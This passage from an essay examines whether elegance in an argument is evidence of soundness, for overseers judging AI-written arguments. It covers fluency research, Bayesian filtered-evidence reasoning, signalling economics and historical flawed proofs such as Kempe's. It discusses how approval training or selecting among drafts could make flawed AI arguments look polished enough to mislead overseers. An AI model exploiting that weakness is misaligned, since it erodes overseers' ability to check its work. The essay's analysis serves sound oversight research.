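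The experimenters made participants hurry, and someone with time to count the dots would not need to rely on symmetry. The result therefore applies best to overseers who cannot check an argument or don't have time to. Symmetry is also a visual property of the dots, so it is only loosely related to elegance in an argument, which involves properties of the reasoning such as unity.

### Rhyming sayings

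Rhyme is a kind of polish, so experiments on it bear more directly on one part of elegance. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) noted that people judge familiar sayings more accurate than unfamiliar statements of the same claim. To keep familiarity from affecting their results, they collected 30 rhyming sayings that their participants did not know, according to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*. They made a second version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym. In "Caution and measure will win you treasure", for example, "treasure" became "riches".

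McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, found that people judged rhyming sayings to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour than non-rhyming versions of the same sayings. For example, they judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to be more accurate than a version ending in "unmasks". The difference shrank when the experimenters told participants to separate a saying's wording from its content.

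The usual explanation, that rhyme makes a sentence easier to process, may be only partly right. *Parallelisms and deviations*, a study of poetic language, reports that when researchers reword proverbs to remove rhyme and metre, the new versions are usually a word or two longer. Readers find them less succinct and less memorable, but easier to understand. A rhyming proverb may therefore sound pleasant but be harder to understand, and its appeal could come from its compactness. That would make it more like an elegant argument, but it would no longer be a clear case of people mistaking ease for truth. However, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh changed only the last word, so length can explain little of their result.

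The caution's effect is the most encouraging finding for anyone who hopes to train overseers. The caution worked at the moment of judgement, whereas research cited by a reviewer in the *Peer Review File* suggests that warnings about repetition work only when people first meet a statement. This may be because readers can see a rhyme on the page, but cannot see that a statement feels familiar because they have met it before. Polish in an argument is visible too. Economy is harder to set aside, because how few steps an argument takes may be part of its content.

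### Irrelevant neuroscience and equations

Two well-known experiments used explanations and research summaries, which are more like the material that overseers read. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Some were good and others merely restated the finding in different words. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain activity in a way that added nothing to the logic. The readers were 81 people with no training in neuroscience, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to the untrained readers and the students, but not to the experts.

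In 2015, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the same effect of superfluous neuroscience in experiments with 385 college students. Adding brain images to the text made no further difference.

In 2012 the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of the research in two abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. He had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of them, with an equation that made no sense there. Readers tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not.

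These results are evidence that readers can be impressed for bad reasons, but they do not support the fluency theory. An irrelevant equation makes a text longer and probably harder to read, so if only ease mattered, it should have lowered the ratings. Readers may instead have taken technical language as a sign of expertise, or felt that the text had explained the matter by giving a mechanism, which is closer to Nguyen's account. An overseer could therefore overrate both smooth and difficult arguments, for different reasons, and a rule against trusting smooth arguments would correct only the first error.

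In both experiments, knowledge of the relevant field protected readers. Weisberg's students had some training and were still misled, so a little knowledge may not be enough. Eriksson's readers all held advanced degrees, which suggests that general education isn't enough either.

### When ease is a good cue

Every experiment on contrast, repetition, symmetry or rhyme can show at most that people rely on ease when deciding what to believe, not whether this usually misleads them. This is because the experimenter has to make true and false statements equally easy to find out whether ease affects belief. Similarly, people who judge distance partly by haze would make mistakes in a room that an experimenter had filled with smoke, but would still do well outdoors.

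In reply to the fluency theory, Unkelbach argues that people have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth because it usually is one. If so, they should be able to unlearn it. He asked participants to judge easy statements, such as the claim that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and told them after each answer whether they were right. The true statements were always in faint print and the false ones in clear print. When participants then judged statements whose truth they did not know, they were more inclined to believe the faint ones. They were also more inclined to believe new statements than repeated ones, although the training had linked truth only to the clarity of the print.

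Silva and colleagues found limits to this relearning. In an experiment with 45 students, it was harder to teach people that repetition was a sign of falsehood than to teach them that clear print was. In a second experiment, they taught people to distrust clear print and then varied print and repetition together. Participants distrusted the clearly printed statements but still believed the repeated ones. A short lesson may not be enough to undo a lifetime's experience that repeated statements tend to be true.

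Silva and colleagues give two reasons why that experience might be sound. People mostly say what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many false ones. Suppose 100 people state the year of an event. Forty give the right year, and the other sixty are spread evenly over twenty wrong years. A listener hears the right year forty times and each wrong year three times, so the most familiar answer is correct even though most speakers are mistaken. Familiarity would mislead the listener if all sixty gave the same wrong year.

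There is also reason to expect better arguments to be easier to read. As Schwarz points out, coherent material is easier to process than material that contradicts itself or conflicts with what the reader knows. The reviewer in the *Peer Review File* calls fluency a "valid correlate" of all the main criteria for truth, and says the problem is that people fail to notice when the ease has some other source. This partly supports the view that elegance is evidence of truth, because when a single governing idea makes an argument easy to follow, the ease comes from the reasoning rather than the print.

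But this defence works much better for contradictions than for omissions. A false step may conflict with something the reader knows, and the resulting difficulty is a useful warning. Leaving out a premise creates no such conflict and even makes the argument easier to follow, so ease of reading can mislead the reader about whether the argument is complete.

Overseers may also lack the feedback they need to correct the cue. Unkelbach's participants learned quickly because they were told after each answer whether it was right, but someone who judges arguments that nobody can fully check rarely finds out. Overseers could practise on arguments with known flaws, though Silva and colleagues' results suggest that what they learn about one source of ease may not carry over to another.

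### Single sentences and long arguments

Most of this research used single sentences. Participants in the trivia experiments read a claim with no supporting reasons, and the experimenters often chose claims whose truth people would not know. Ease may well matter most in that situation. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people use a weak cue when they have nothing better and give it less weight when a more informative one is available. An argument contains its own evidence, so a careful reader has a better cue than ease.

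Knowledge and effort both appear to reduce the effect. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compares a model in which ease takes precedence over knowledge with one in which knowledge comes first. Two new experiments with 324 participants favoured the second model. Stump and colleagues cite evidence that repetition has less influence on people with the motivation and mental capacity to think. In their first experiment, people who preferred to deliberate were also less susceptible.

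These findings are only partly reassuring. Overseers are usually motivated, but they may lack the knowledge to judge a specialised argument, and their attention flags over a long day. They also often work under conditions that strengthen the effect. Schwarz reports that ease has more influence when it changes from one item to the next than when everything a person reads is equally easy or hard. Ease changes in this way when a rater compares a smooth answer with a laboured one side by side.

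None of these experiments varied how economical or unified an argument was while keeping its correctness the same. Contrast, repetition and symmetry affect how easily people take something in, and rhyme adds polish, but a reader of a proof may also enjoy seeing a single idea prove the whole result. That enjoyment could come from ease of reading, from correctly seeing that the parts fit together, or from both. To find out, an experimenter would need pairs of arguments that are equally easy to read but differ in unity, with flawed and sound versions of each, and readers with the time and training to look for the flaw. Studies of mathematicians and their students at least use proofs and trained readers.

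## The view that it depends on how the argument was selected

A third view is that the value of elegance as evidence varies with how an argument was produced and selected. It depends on how much more often sound arguments are elegant than flawed ones are, among those that a particular author produced and chose to show in a particular way.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds that an argument is sound are the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is flawed. Bayes' rule gives the new odds once a reader has noticed that the argument is elegant:

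odds after = odds before × (share of sound arguments that are elegant ÷ share of flawed arguments that are elegant)

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the likelihood ratio. Elegance is evidence that an argument is sound if the ratio is above 1, evidence that it is unsound if the ratio is below 1, and no evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1.

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's arguments are sound, so the starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 50 per cent of the sound arguments and 20 per cent of the flawed ones are elegant, the ratio is 50/20, or 2.5, and the new odds are 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75. The probability that an elegant argument is sound is then 3.75/4.75, or 0.79. Now suppose the developer trains the model for approval, and nearly everything it writes becomes elegant. The table gives the results for two possible cases. All the figures are invented.

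| How the model came to write this way | Sound arguments that are elegant | Flawed arguments that are elegant | Probability that an elegant argument is sound | Probability that an inelegant argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training for approval | 50% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Training polishes everything | 90% | 85% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Training polishes flawed arguments more | 80% | 90% | 0.57 | 0.75 |

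When training polishes all arguments, elegance is almost no evidence of soundness, because the probability that an elegant argument is sound is 0.61, barely above the starting figure of 0.60. When training polishes flawed arguments more than sound ones, an elegant argument is less likely to be sound than one picked at random, and the overseer should prefer clumsy arguments. An overseer who learned to trust elegance before the training would still put the probability at 0.79 in both cases. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether real training has these effects.

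Selection can do the same damage even if the author never learns to write better. Suppose an author has settled on a conclusion, drafts several independent arguments for it, and shows an elegant one if there is one. Drafts for a true conclusion are sound and elegant half the time, while drafts for a false one are flawed and elegant a fifth of the time. With one draft, the ratio is 2.5, as before. With five drafts, the author finds an elegant one 97 per cent of the time for a true conclusion and 67 per cent of the time for a false one, and the probability that the elegant argument is sound drops from 0.79 to 0.68. With twenty drafts, which a model can produce in minutes, the probability is 0.60, and the reader learns almost nothing from the elegance.

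Selecting arguments for elegance is harmless if they have already been checked. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a 2026 lecture, the Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) writes that as results enter textbooks, mathematicians slowly restate the important ones in their natural generality and give each "its right proof rather than its first proof". Textbook proofs are therefore both elegant and almost always sound, but much of the elegance came after other people had accepted the result. Someone who learned mathematics from textbooks could easily conclude that elegant arguments are reliable, which is true of textbook proofs but does not follow for a proof that nobody has checked yet.

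### Filtered evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality and AI, illustrated the general problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a seller who hires a clever arguer to persuade a buyer that a closed box contains a diamond. The arguer may not lie but may leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. With enough such signs to choose from, the arguer can make a strong-looking case for any box using only true statements.

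Yudkowsky's solution is that the buyer should not reason from the blue stamp alone. The buyer should reason from the fact that a speaker with a certain way of choosing what to mention mentioned the blue stamp. A coin shows how much this can matter. The coin is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky remarks that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything. He gives no figures, but Bayes' rule supplies them, since each head doubles the odds in favour of heads and each tail halves them:

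- If the speaker picked those three flips before looking at any of them, the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 0.89.
- If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three to report, the probability is 0.59. A coin that favours tails would allow such a report 70 per cent of the time, and one that favours heads nearly always.
- If the speaker reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 0.06.

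The report is true and identical in all three cases. Similarly, two overseers could read the same elegant proof and reasonably reach different verdicts if one believes it was the author's only attempt and the other believes the author discarded nineteen others.

An earlier essay in the same series, *The Bottom Line*, compares the arguer with a curious inquirer, who examines the boxes before writing down a probability. The inquirer's probability depends on the signs, and so on what the boxes contain, while the arguer's conclusion depends only on which owner paid more.

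This goes too far if applied to the whole argument and not just its last line. The arguer will always conclude that the box holds a diamond, but cannot always find good reasons. A strong case from a paid advocate is still some evidence, because advocates for false claims often have only weak ones. Yudkowsky accepted something similar in a reply to a reader, saying that the buyer's confidence should rise with each point the arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because stopping suggests that there are no more points. On this reasoning, brevity can count against an advocate who is listing signs of a diamond, although a proof needs only one chain of reasoning and can stop when that is complete.

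Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea to dismiss any unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. A person who already knows the best arguments on the other side has no reason to imagine further ones, and a fact such as the blue stamp is still true even if someone selected it to make a case. The danger of being misled is greatest for someone who hears an argument for the first time and from one side only, as an overseer usually does when reading a single model's answer.

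### The cost of a signal

Economists have studied when a buyer or an employer can learn from someone who wants to be believed. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, a signal is informative when good candidates can send it so much more easily than poor ones that only the good ones find it worthwhile, even though anyone could send it. Hardy's inference from Ramanujan's formulas has this form.

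A signal stops working when everybody can produce it with little effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. Before language models were widely used, employers favoured proposals tailored to the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average raised the chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on a site where prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favour these proposals, because tailoring took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. After language models spread, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

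Galdin and Silbert then estimated how hiring would change if written proposals carried no information. In their simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same site and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent after the AI tool arrived. Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead. These may have been a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could see, such as reputation on the site, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

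The same mechanism should apply to elegant arguments, even though they differ from tailored proposals and an employer eventually sees whether the work is any good. A language model can easily produce polished prose, whether the reasoning underneath is sound or flawed. Economy and unity may remain more reliable signs of soundness, because a flawed argument can have them only if a single idea seems to establish the conclusion. Such ideas are harder to find than smooth sentences, but they do exist, as Perron's argument shows.

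Sophisticated readers can sometimes protect themselves. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the outcome. If the decision-maker understands their motives, knows which facts matter, and assumes the worst about whatever they leave out, even a single interested party may end up revealing everything. A seller with a good product then has to say so, and buyers can infer that sellers who stay silent have worse products. An overseer could likewise treat every unsupported assumption in an argument as false until the author defends it.

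But this works only if the overseer knows what the argument should contain, and many readers of Steiner's argument would not notice that the existence proof is missing. Milgrom and Roberts find that a naive or poorly informed decision-maker cannot generally rely even on competition between interested parties, although competition helps if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Debate is partly an attempt to create that opposition.

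Knowing both rates exactly does not fully protect the overseer either, if the author controls them. Suppose 60 of the 100 arguments are sound, and the overseer accepts an argument only if it is at least 80 per cent likely to be sound. Without any signal, the overseer accepts none. Now suppose the author knows which arguments are flawed, and makes all 60 sound ones and 15 of the flawed ones elegant. An elegant argument is then exactly 80 per cent likely to be sound, so an overseer who reasons perfectly accepts all 75. Of these, 15 are flawed, which is the highest error rate the overseer tolerates.

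Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, examined what a decision-maker should do when people adjust their data to get a better decision. The more the decision depends on the data, the more people manipulate it, and the less informative it becomes. They show that the decision-maker does better by committing in advance to give the data less weight than it seems to deserve. This supports having raters partly discount elegance, and keep to that discount even when a particular argument looks too good to need it.

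### Tao on the broken signal

Mathematicians used to get a useful warning from bad writing. Experienced mathematicians form an impression of how convincing a proof is well before they have checked its steps, which Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, call its "smell". People with good intuition tend to write proofs that are largely correct and whose errors others can repair, while people without it leave enough superficial problems to arouse suspicion. A proof smells better when it makes clear which step contains the main difficulty and which steps are routine. Klowden and Tao think this also makes a proof more robust, since a local mistake is easier to repair when the overall strategy is clear. Referees have come to depend on smell more than they should because papers in some fields now run to over a hundred pages.

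In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao said that bad writing used to be a sign of bad mathematics, because terrible mathematicians were also terrible mathematical writers who emphasised the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he describes flawed AI proofs that look perfect but contain subtle errors that, on inspection, no human would have made.

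The remark concerns how AI systems' flawed proofs read, however few there are, so it doesn't depend on the systems being bad at mathematics, which they no longer are. In Bayes' rule, the starting odds that a proof is sound have improved, while the likelihood ratio for elegance has moved towards 1. If 95 per cent of a system's proofs are sound and elegance carries no information, an elegant proof is still about 95 per cent likely to be sound, but the reader's grounds for trusting it are the system's record.

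In his essay, Tao adds that a proof can be "too slickly written". Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and these show readers where to slow down. Heavy polishing by an AI system can remove these signs along with the typing errors, so that hard steps look as easy as routine ones. An overseer with an hour to check a long proof then has little idea which steps to focus on. Polish can therefore make even sound arguments harder to check, and the likelihood ratio does not measure this effect.

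Some statistical evidence suggests that signals in scientific writing have changed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and checked whether papers posted since 2023 had later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers that seemed to be written without a language model, but with a lower chance among papers that showed signs of one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

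Such a reversal resembles the last row of the table, where attractive arguments are the ones to worry about. But complex writing in this sense is close to the opposite of economy, and publication is only a rough guide to whether a paper is sound. Kusumegi and colleagues also do not claim to have shown causation. Authors with weaker results may have relied more on language models.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

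In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, as did the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of these arguments had to be wrong. Alexander decided that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors of archaeology instead.

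Alexander calls this state epistemic learned helplessness and defends it with Bayes' rule. If a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, the likelihood ratio is 1, so how convincing it sounds is no evidence and one should keep one's earlier opinion. He thinks most people should treat most clever arguments this way, since otherwise any smooth talker could lead them into anything.

One objection is that the policy also shuts out good arguments. Alexander says he would refuse to change his mind about the Early Bronze Age even if an argument made complete sense to him, so a correct revision of Bronze Age history would not persuade him either. He responds that he applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He is also glad that some people never develop this habit. They are more likely to become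 cranks or terrorists, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong and publicize the possibility enough for everyone else to consider it.

Keeping one's earlier opinion is a good answer for a newspaper reader, who can leave the Bronze Age to archaeologists, but a weaker one for an overseer, who may be the last person to look at an argument before somebody acts on it and may have no experts to defer to if the argument is new. It also means treating all of an author's arguments alike. An overseer who starts out 60 per cent confident that each argument is sound, and requires 80 per cent to accept one, would reject them all, including the 60 sound ones in each hundred.

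The policy is also stricter than the reasoning behind it justifies. Bayes' rule gives Alexander a reason to ignore how convincing an argument sounds, but not to ignore what he can check. Even a reader with no training in archaeology could look up whether one of Velikovsky's sources supports the claim he cites it for. An overseer can likewise ignore an argument's elegance and still run the code or test a formula on a few numbers.

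### Estimating the two rates

The main practical difficulty is that an overseer rarely knows either rate. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay when he asked what filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply to what they tell people. Without an answer, the advice to consider how a speaker selected the evidence is correct but hard to follow. The rates also depend on which group of arguments the overseer has in mind. Ramanujan's formulas deserved more trust on continued fractions than on primes, and a model's proofs may likewise deserve a different level of trust from its policy advice. The rates may also change with each new version of the model.

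An overseer can still learn something from flawed arguments alone. Alexander's survey of cranks gave a crude but high estimate of how often wrong arguments sound convincing. No more than 100 per cent of sound arguments can be elegant, so if 85 per cent of flawed ones are, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18. In the running example, the probability that an elegant argument is sound would then be at most 0.64. Researchers can collect flawed arguments by asking a model to defend claims they know to be false, although its deliberate errors may look different from its unintended ones.

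If experts graded enough solutions for both correctness and exposition, the grades could show how often sound arguments read well and how often flawed ones do. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), specialists refereed 39 solutions that four AI systems had written to ten research-level mathematics problems. For seven of the problems, the referees considered at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. Tao notes that they also assessed the quality of the exposition. Thirty-nine solutions are too few to estimate either rate precisely, and good exposition is mostly a matter of polish, so referees would need to grade the proofs' economy and unity separately.

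Training can preserve elegance as a sign of soundness if developers reward correctness as well as approval wherever a proof checker or software tests can settle the matter. An elegant but flawed argument then loses its reward whenever a check catches it. Suppose this reduces the share of flawed arguments that are elegant from 85 to 50 per cent, while 90 per cent of sound ones remain elegant. The probability that an elegant argument is sound then rises from 0.61 to 0.73, even if the model makes as many errors as before. It is uncertain whether the improvement extends to arguments that no check covers, where an overseer would most want to use elegance as a guide. The model's arguments might become more careful in general, or only in situations that resemble those where it was checked.

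Rewarding correctness alone can also break the link between elegance and correctness, by producing arguments that are correct but ugly. Klowden and Tao point to AlphaProof, an AI system whose solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad passed formal verification despite many redundant or inexplicable steps. A human contestant who wrote that way would probably have been confused, but the ugliness of AlphaProof's solutions was no reason to doubt them.

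## Elegant proofs that failed and ugly ones that held

AlphaProof's solutions were ugly but correct. Mathematicians have also accepted attractive proofs that turned out to be wrong. The best known is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for eleven years. Most of it is sound, and the error is easy to miss even for a reader who knows it is there.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

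According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, after noticing that four colours were enough for the counties of England. Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics under Arthur Cayley at Cambridge, published his proof in 1879. Sipka goes through it case by case in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*.

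Kempe first showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. For these, Euler's formula gives

countries + meeting points = borders + 2.

Three borders end at each meeting point and each border has two ends, so there are two-thirds as many meeting points as borders. Each border separates two countries, so if every country had six or more borders, there would be at most one-third as many countries as borders. The total number of countries and meeting points would then be no greater than the number of borders, but Euler's formula requires it to be greater by two. At least one country must therefore have fewer than six borders.

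Next, Kempe removed such a country, X. He told the reader to cut a piece of paper to the shape of X, stick it over X, and extend the surrounding borders until they met at a point on the patch. This leaves a map with one fewer country. If four colours are enough for every map of that size, the reader can colour it, peel off the patch and look for a colour for X. One is available unless X's neighbours already use all four.

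Kempe's proof is correct for the case where X has four neighbours, A, B, C and D in order around it, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. Kempe considered the red-green chain containing A, which consists of every country that a traveller from A could reach by passing only through red and green countries. Swapping red and green throughout this chain leaves the map properly coloured, because the countries bordering the chain are blue or yellow. If C is not in the chain, the swap turns A green and leaves C green, so red is free for X. If C is in the chain, the chain and X form a ring with B on one side and D on the other, and no blue-yellow chain can cross it. Swapping blue and yellow in B's chain therefore turns B yellow and leaves D yellow, so blue is free for X.

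Suppose X has five neighbours, A to E, coloured red, blue, yellow, green and blue. If A's red-yellow chain does not reach C, or its red-green chain does not reach D, a single exchange frees red as before. Otherwise there are two rings. The red-yellow ring through A and C separates B from D, so Kempe could exchange blue and green in B's chain, turning B green without changing D. The red-green ring through A and D separates E from C, so he could exchange blue and yellow in E's chain, turning E yellow without changing C. X's neighbours would then be red, green, yellow, green and yellow, leaving blue for X.

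Each exchange is valid on its own, but Kempe made both, and the two chains can touch. If a green country in B's chain borders a yellow country in E's chain, both turn blue. Making the exchanges one after the other does not help, because the first may recolour part of the ring that the second depends on. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which the method fails, and wrote that either exchange "prevents the other from being of any avail".

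Heawood's map can be coloured with four colours, so, as *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) notes, he had refuted Kempe's argument but not the theorem. In 1921, Alfred Errera found a smaller counterexample to the argument, equivalent to a map of 17 countries, according to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020).

Heawood also used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough. The only hard case is a country whose five neighbours all have different colours. The four-neighbour argument then needs only one exchange to free a colour, so there is no second exchange to interfere with it.

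### Why the error lasted eleven years

Readers had several reasons to trust Kempe. Wilson, in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, reports that J. J. Sylvester commissioned the paper for the new *American Journal of Mathematics*. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, the mathematician Story read it before publication and simplified parts of it without finding the error. Kempe then published two improved versions. The second prompted the Edinburgh physicist P. G. Tait to write his own proof in 1880. Tait's proof was also wrong and, according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), also stood for eleven years. Kempe himself reported Heawood's discovery to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not repair his own proof.

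Sipka suggests two further reasons, both to do with presentation. Kempe's 16 diagrams were simple and mostly illustrated definitions, and none showed the method at work on a complicated map. Almost everything else was prose, well written but hard to check. If Sipka is right, the paper's polish helped to hide the error. Its reliance on one idea may have helped too. Kempe exchanges colours along a chain in every hard case, and a reader who has just seen this work with four neighbours has little reason to expect it to fail with five.

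These are a modern reader's explanations, however. Sipka, Wilson and MacTutor quote nobody from the 1880s who accepted the proof because it was elegant. Heawood called it the "now apparently recognised proof", which confirms that mathematicians accepted it but doesn't explain why. The author's connections, the earlier check and the lack of any known map needing five colours would explain its acceptance equally well.

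### Steiner, Dirichlet and the missing minimum

Steiner's argument about the circle has a different kind of gap, because it doesn't prove that a best curve exists. An account published by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) describes one version. Half of the curve rests on a straight line, which it meets at A and B. Let P be any point on this half. If the angle APB is not a right angle, the half can be hinged at P and opened or closed until it is. The regions between the curve and the segments AP and PB keep their shape, while the triangle APB grows, because a triangle with two fixed sides is largest when they are perpendicular. The curve then encloses more area with the same length. Only a semicircle has a right angle at every P, so any other curve can be improved.

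Wiegert, in *The Sagacity of Circles*, calls Steiner's proof elegant, and nearly all of the argument depends on a single hinge. But this is again a modern judgement, and readers had believed the conclusion since antiquity. Steiner published his proofs in 1838. According to Chalmers' *Homework 2*, a university exercise sheet, Steiner's Berlin colleague Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet tried unsuccessfully to convince him that he also had to show that a best curve exists. Complete proofs came about forty years after Steiner's.

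Dirichlet relied on the same kind of assumption in his own lectures. Suppose someone fixes the temperature at every point on the surface of a solid body and wants to know the temperatures inside once they have settled. For any smooth way u of filling in the interior, one can calculate an "energy", which adds up the squares of the rates at which u changes in the three directions:

D(u) = ∫∫∫ (u_x² + u_y² + u_z²) dx dy dz.

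If some u has the least energy, it also satisfies the equation for settled temperatures. To show that the problem has a solution, it is therefore enough to show that a least energy exists. Dirichlet said this existence was clear in an 1856 lecture, translated in Diagonal Argument's *Weierstrass’s Smackdown of Dirichlet’s Principle* (2020). The energy is never negative, so it cannot fall below a certain level. Dirichlet took for granted that some u reaches that level.

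Karl Weierstrass (1870), in *Über das sogenannte Dirichlet’sche Princip*, showed that this does not follow. His example uses curves φ that run from height −1 at x = −1 to height 1 at x = 1, and the quantity

J(φ) = ∫ (x φ′(x))² dx, taken from −1 to 1.

A curve can stay flat at −1, climb steadily between x = −1/N and x = 1/N, and then stay flat at 1. The climb is steep, but it happens where x is close to zero, and J comes to 2/(3N). With N = 100 that is about 0.007, and a larger N brings it as close to zero as one likes. (Weierstrass used a similar curve without corners.) But no curve can reach this lower limit of zero, because such a curve would have to be flat everywhere and could not climb from −1 to 1.

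The J in Weierstrass's counterexample is not Dirichlet's energy, so he had refuted the reasoning but left the principle itself in doubt. By the time he wrote in 1870, Gauss and William Thomson had used the method, and Bernhard Riemann had based a crucial part of his 1851 thesis on it. Weierstrass mentions that others had already expressed doubts. Around 1900 David Hilbert proved a precise version of the principle that covered the usual applications.

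Elstrodt, in *The Life and Work of Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet (1805–1859)*, calls Dirichlet's principle "deceptively simple". Hilbert later credited its fame partly to the attractive simplicity of its basic idea. His remark is the closest thing in any of these cases to testimony that elegance helped an argument gain acceptance, but he was looking back after about half a century, and the principle had other attractions. Deckelman (2024), in *Electrostatic Origins of the Dirichlet Principle*, traces its appeal to physics, where electric charges settle into the arrangement with the least energy. A physicist who sees the charges settle has no reason to ask whether a least-energy arrangement exists.

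Dirichlet's authority also counted. Deckelman reports Felix Klein's suggestion that Riemann named the principle after Dirichlet out of veneration for his teacher, since the idea was older. In 1846 Carl Jacobi wrote that a proof was highly probable if Gauss vouched for it and an even bet if Augustin-Louis Cauchy did, but "when Dirichlet says it, it is certain". Jacobi was praising Dirichlet's rigour in general, not this argument, but a reader who shared his opinion would hardly have searched Dirichlet's lectures for a missing premise. Dirichlet himself had pressed Steiner to prove existence and then called it clear in a problem of his own, so knowing about a type of gap is not enough to make someone notice it.

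### Lamé and Cauchy

Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem to the Paris Academy of Sciences in March 1847. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Earlier mathematicians had settled a few exponents one at a time, and Lamé seemed to have a single idea that covered them all. For an odd prime n he used a complex number ζ whose nth power is 1 to split the left side into n factors:

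(x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζⁿ⁻¹y) = zⁿ.

He reasoned that if these factors have no common factor, each must be an nth power, and that he could then construct a smaller solution, and from that a smaller one still, without end. Positive whole numbers cannot keep shrinking forever, so no solution could exist.

The inference about powers works for ordinary whole numbers. For example, 4 × 9 is the square of 6, and since 4 and 9 share no factor, each is a square. This works because a whole number splits into primes in only one way. Lamé assumed that the same was true of his new numbers, but unique factorization can fail in such systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, the product (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) is 9, the square of 3, but 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 share no factor and neither is a square.

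Joseph Liouville, the first expert to comment on the proof, questioned the assumption at the same meeting. Within three months he received a letter from Ernst Kummer, who had already shown that the assumption fails for some of the numbers Lamé needed. Kummer found a way around the problem and proved the theorem for many exponents, and Andrew Wiles proved it for all of them in 1995. Lamé's proof had the unity that people admire, but it never won general acceptance because Liouville had asked for the missing premise.

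Cauchy's mistake was in a textbook of 1821. He claimed that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite total at every point, the total is continuous too. His proof splits the sum into its first n terms and a remainder. A small change in x changes the first n terms only slightly, and the remainder is small anyway if n is large, so the total changes only slightly. The trouble is that the n needed to make the remainder small may depend on x and grow without limit near some point. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel gave an exception:

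sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

This series equals x/2 for every x between −π and π. Just below π the sum is therefore about 1.57, but at π every term is zero, so the sum is zero. In the late 1840s, Philipp Ludwig von Seidel and George Gabriel Stokes identified the missing condition, now called uniform convergence, which is that the same n must work for every x. Some historians think Cauchy had a stronger notion of convergence in mind, under which his theorem would be true. The short proof and the natural idea that a sum inherits the properties of its terms may have appealed to readers, but there is no known testimony that elegance persuaded them. Cauchy's authority is also an uncertain explanation, given the odds that Jacobi put on Cauchy's proofs.

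### True conclusions from incomplete proofs

| Argument | What the author took for granted | Who objected, and when | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
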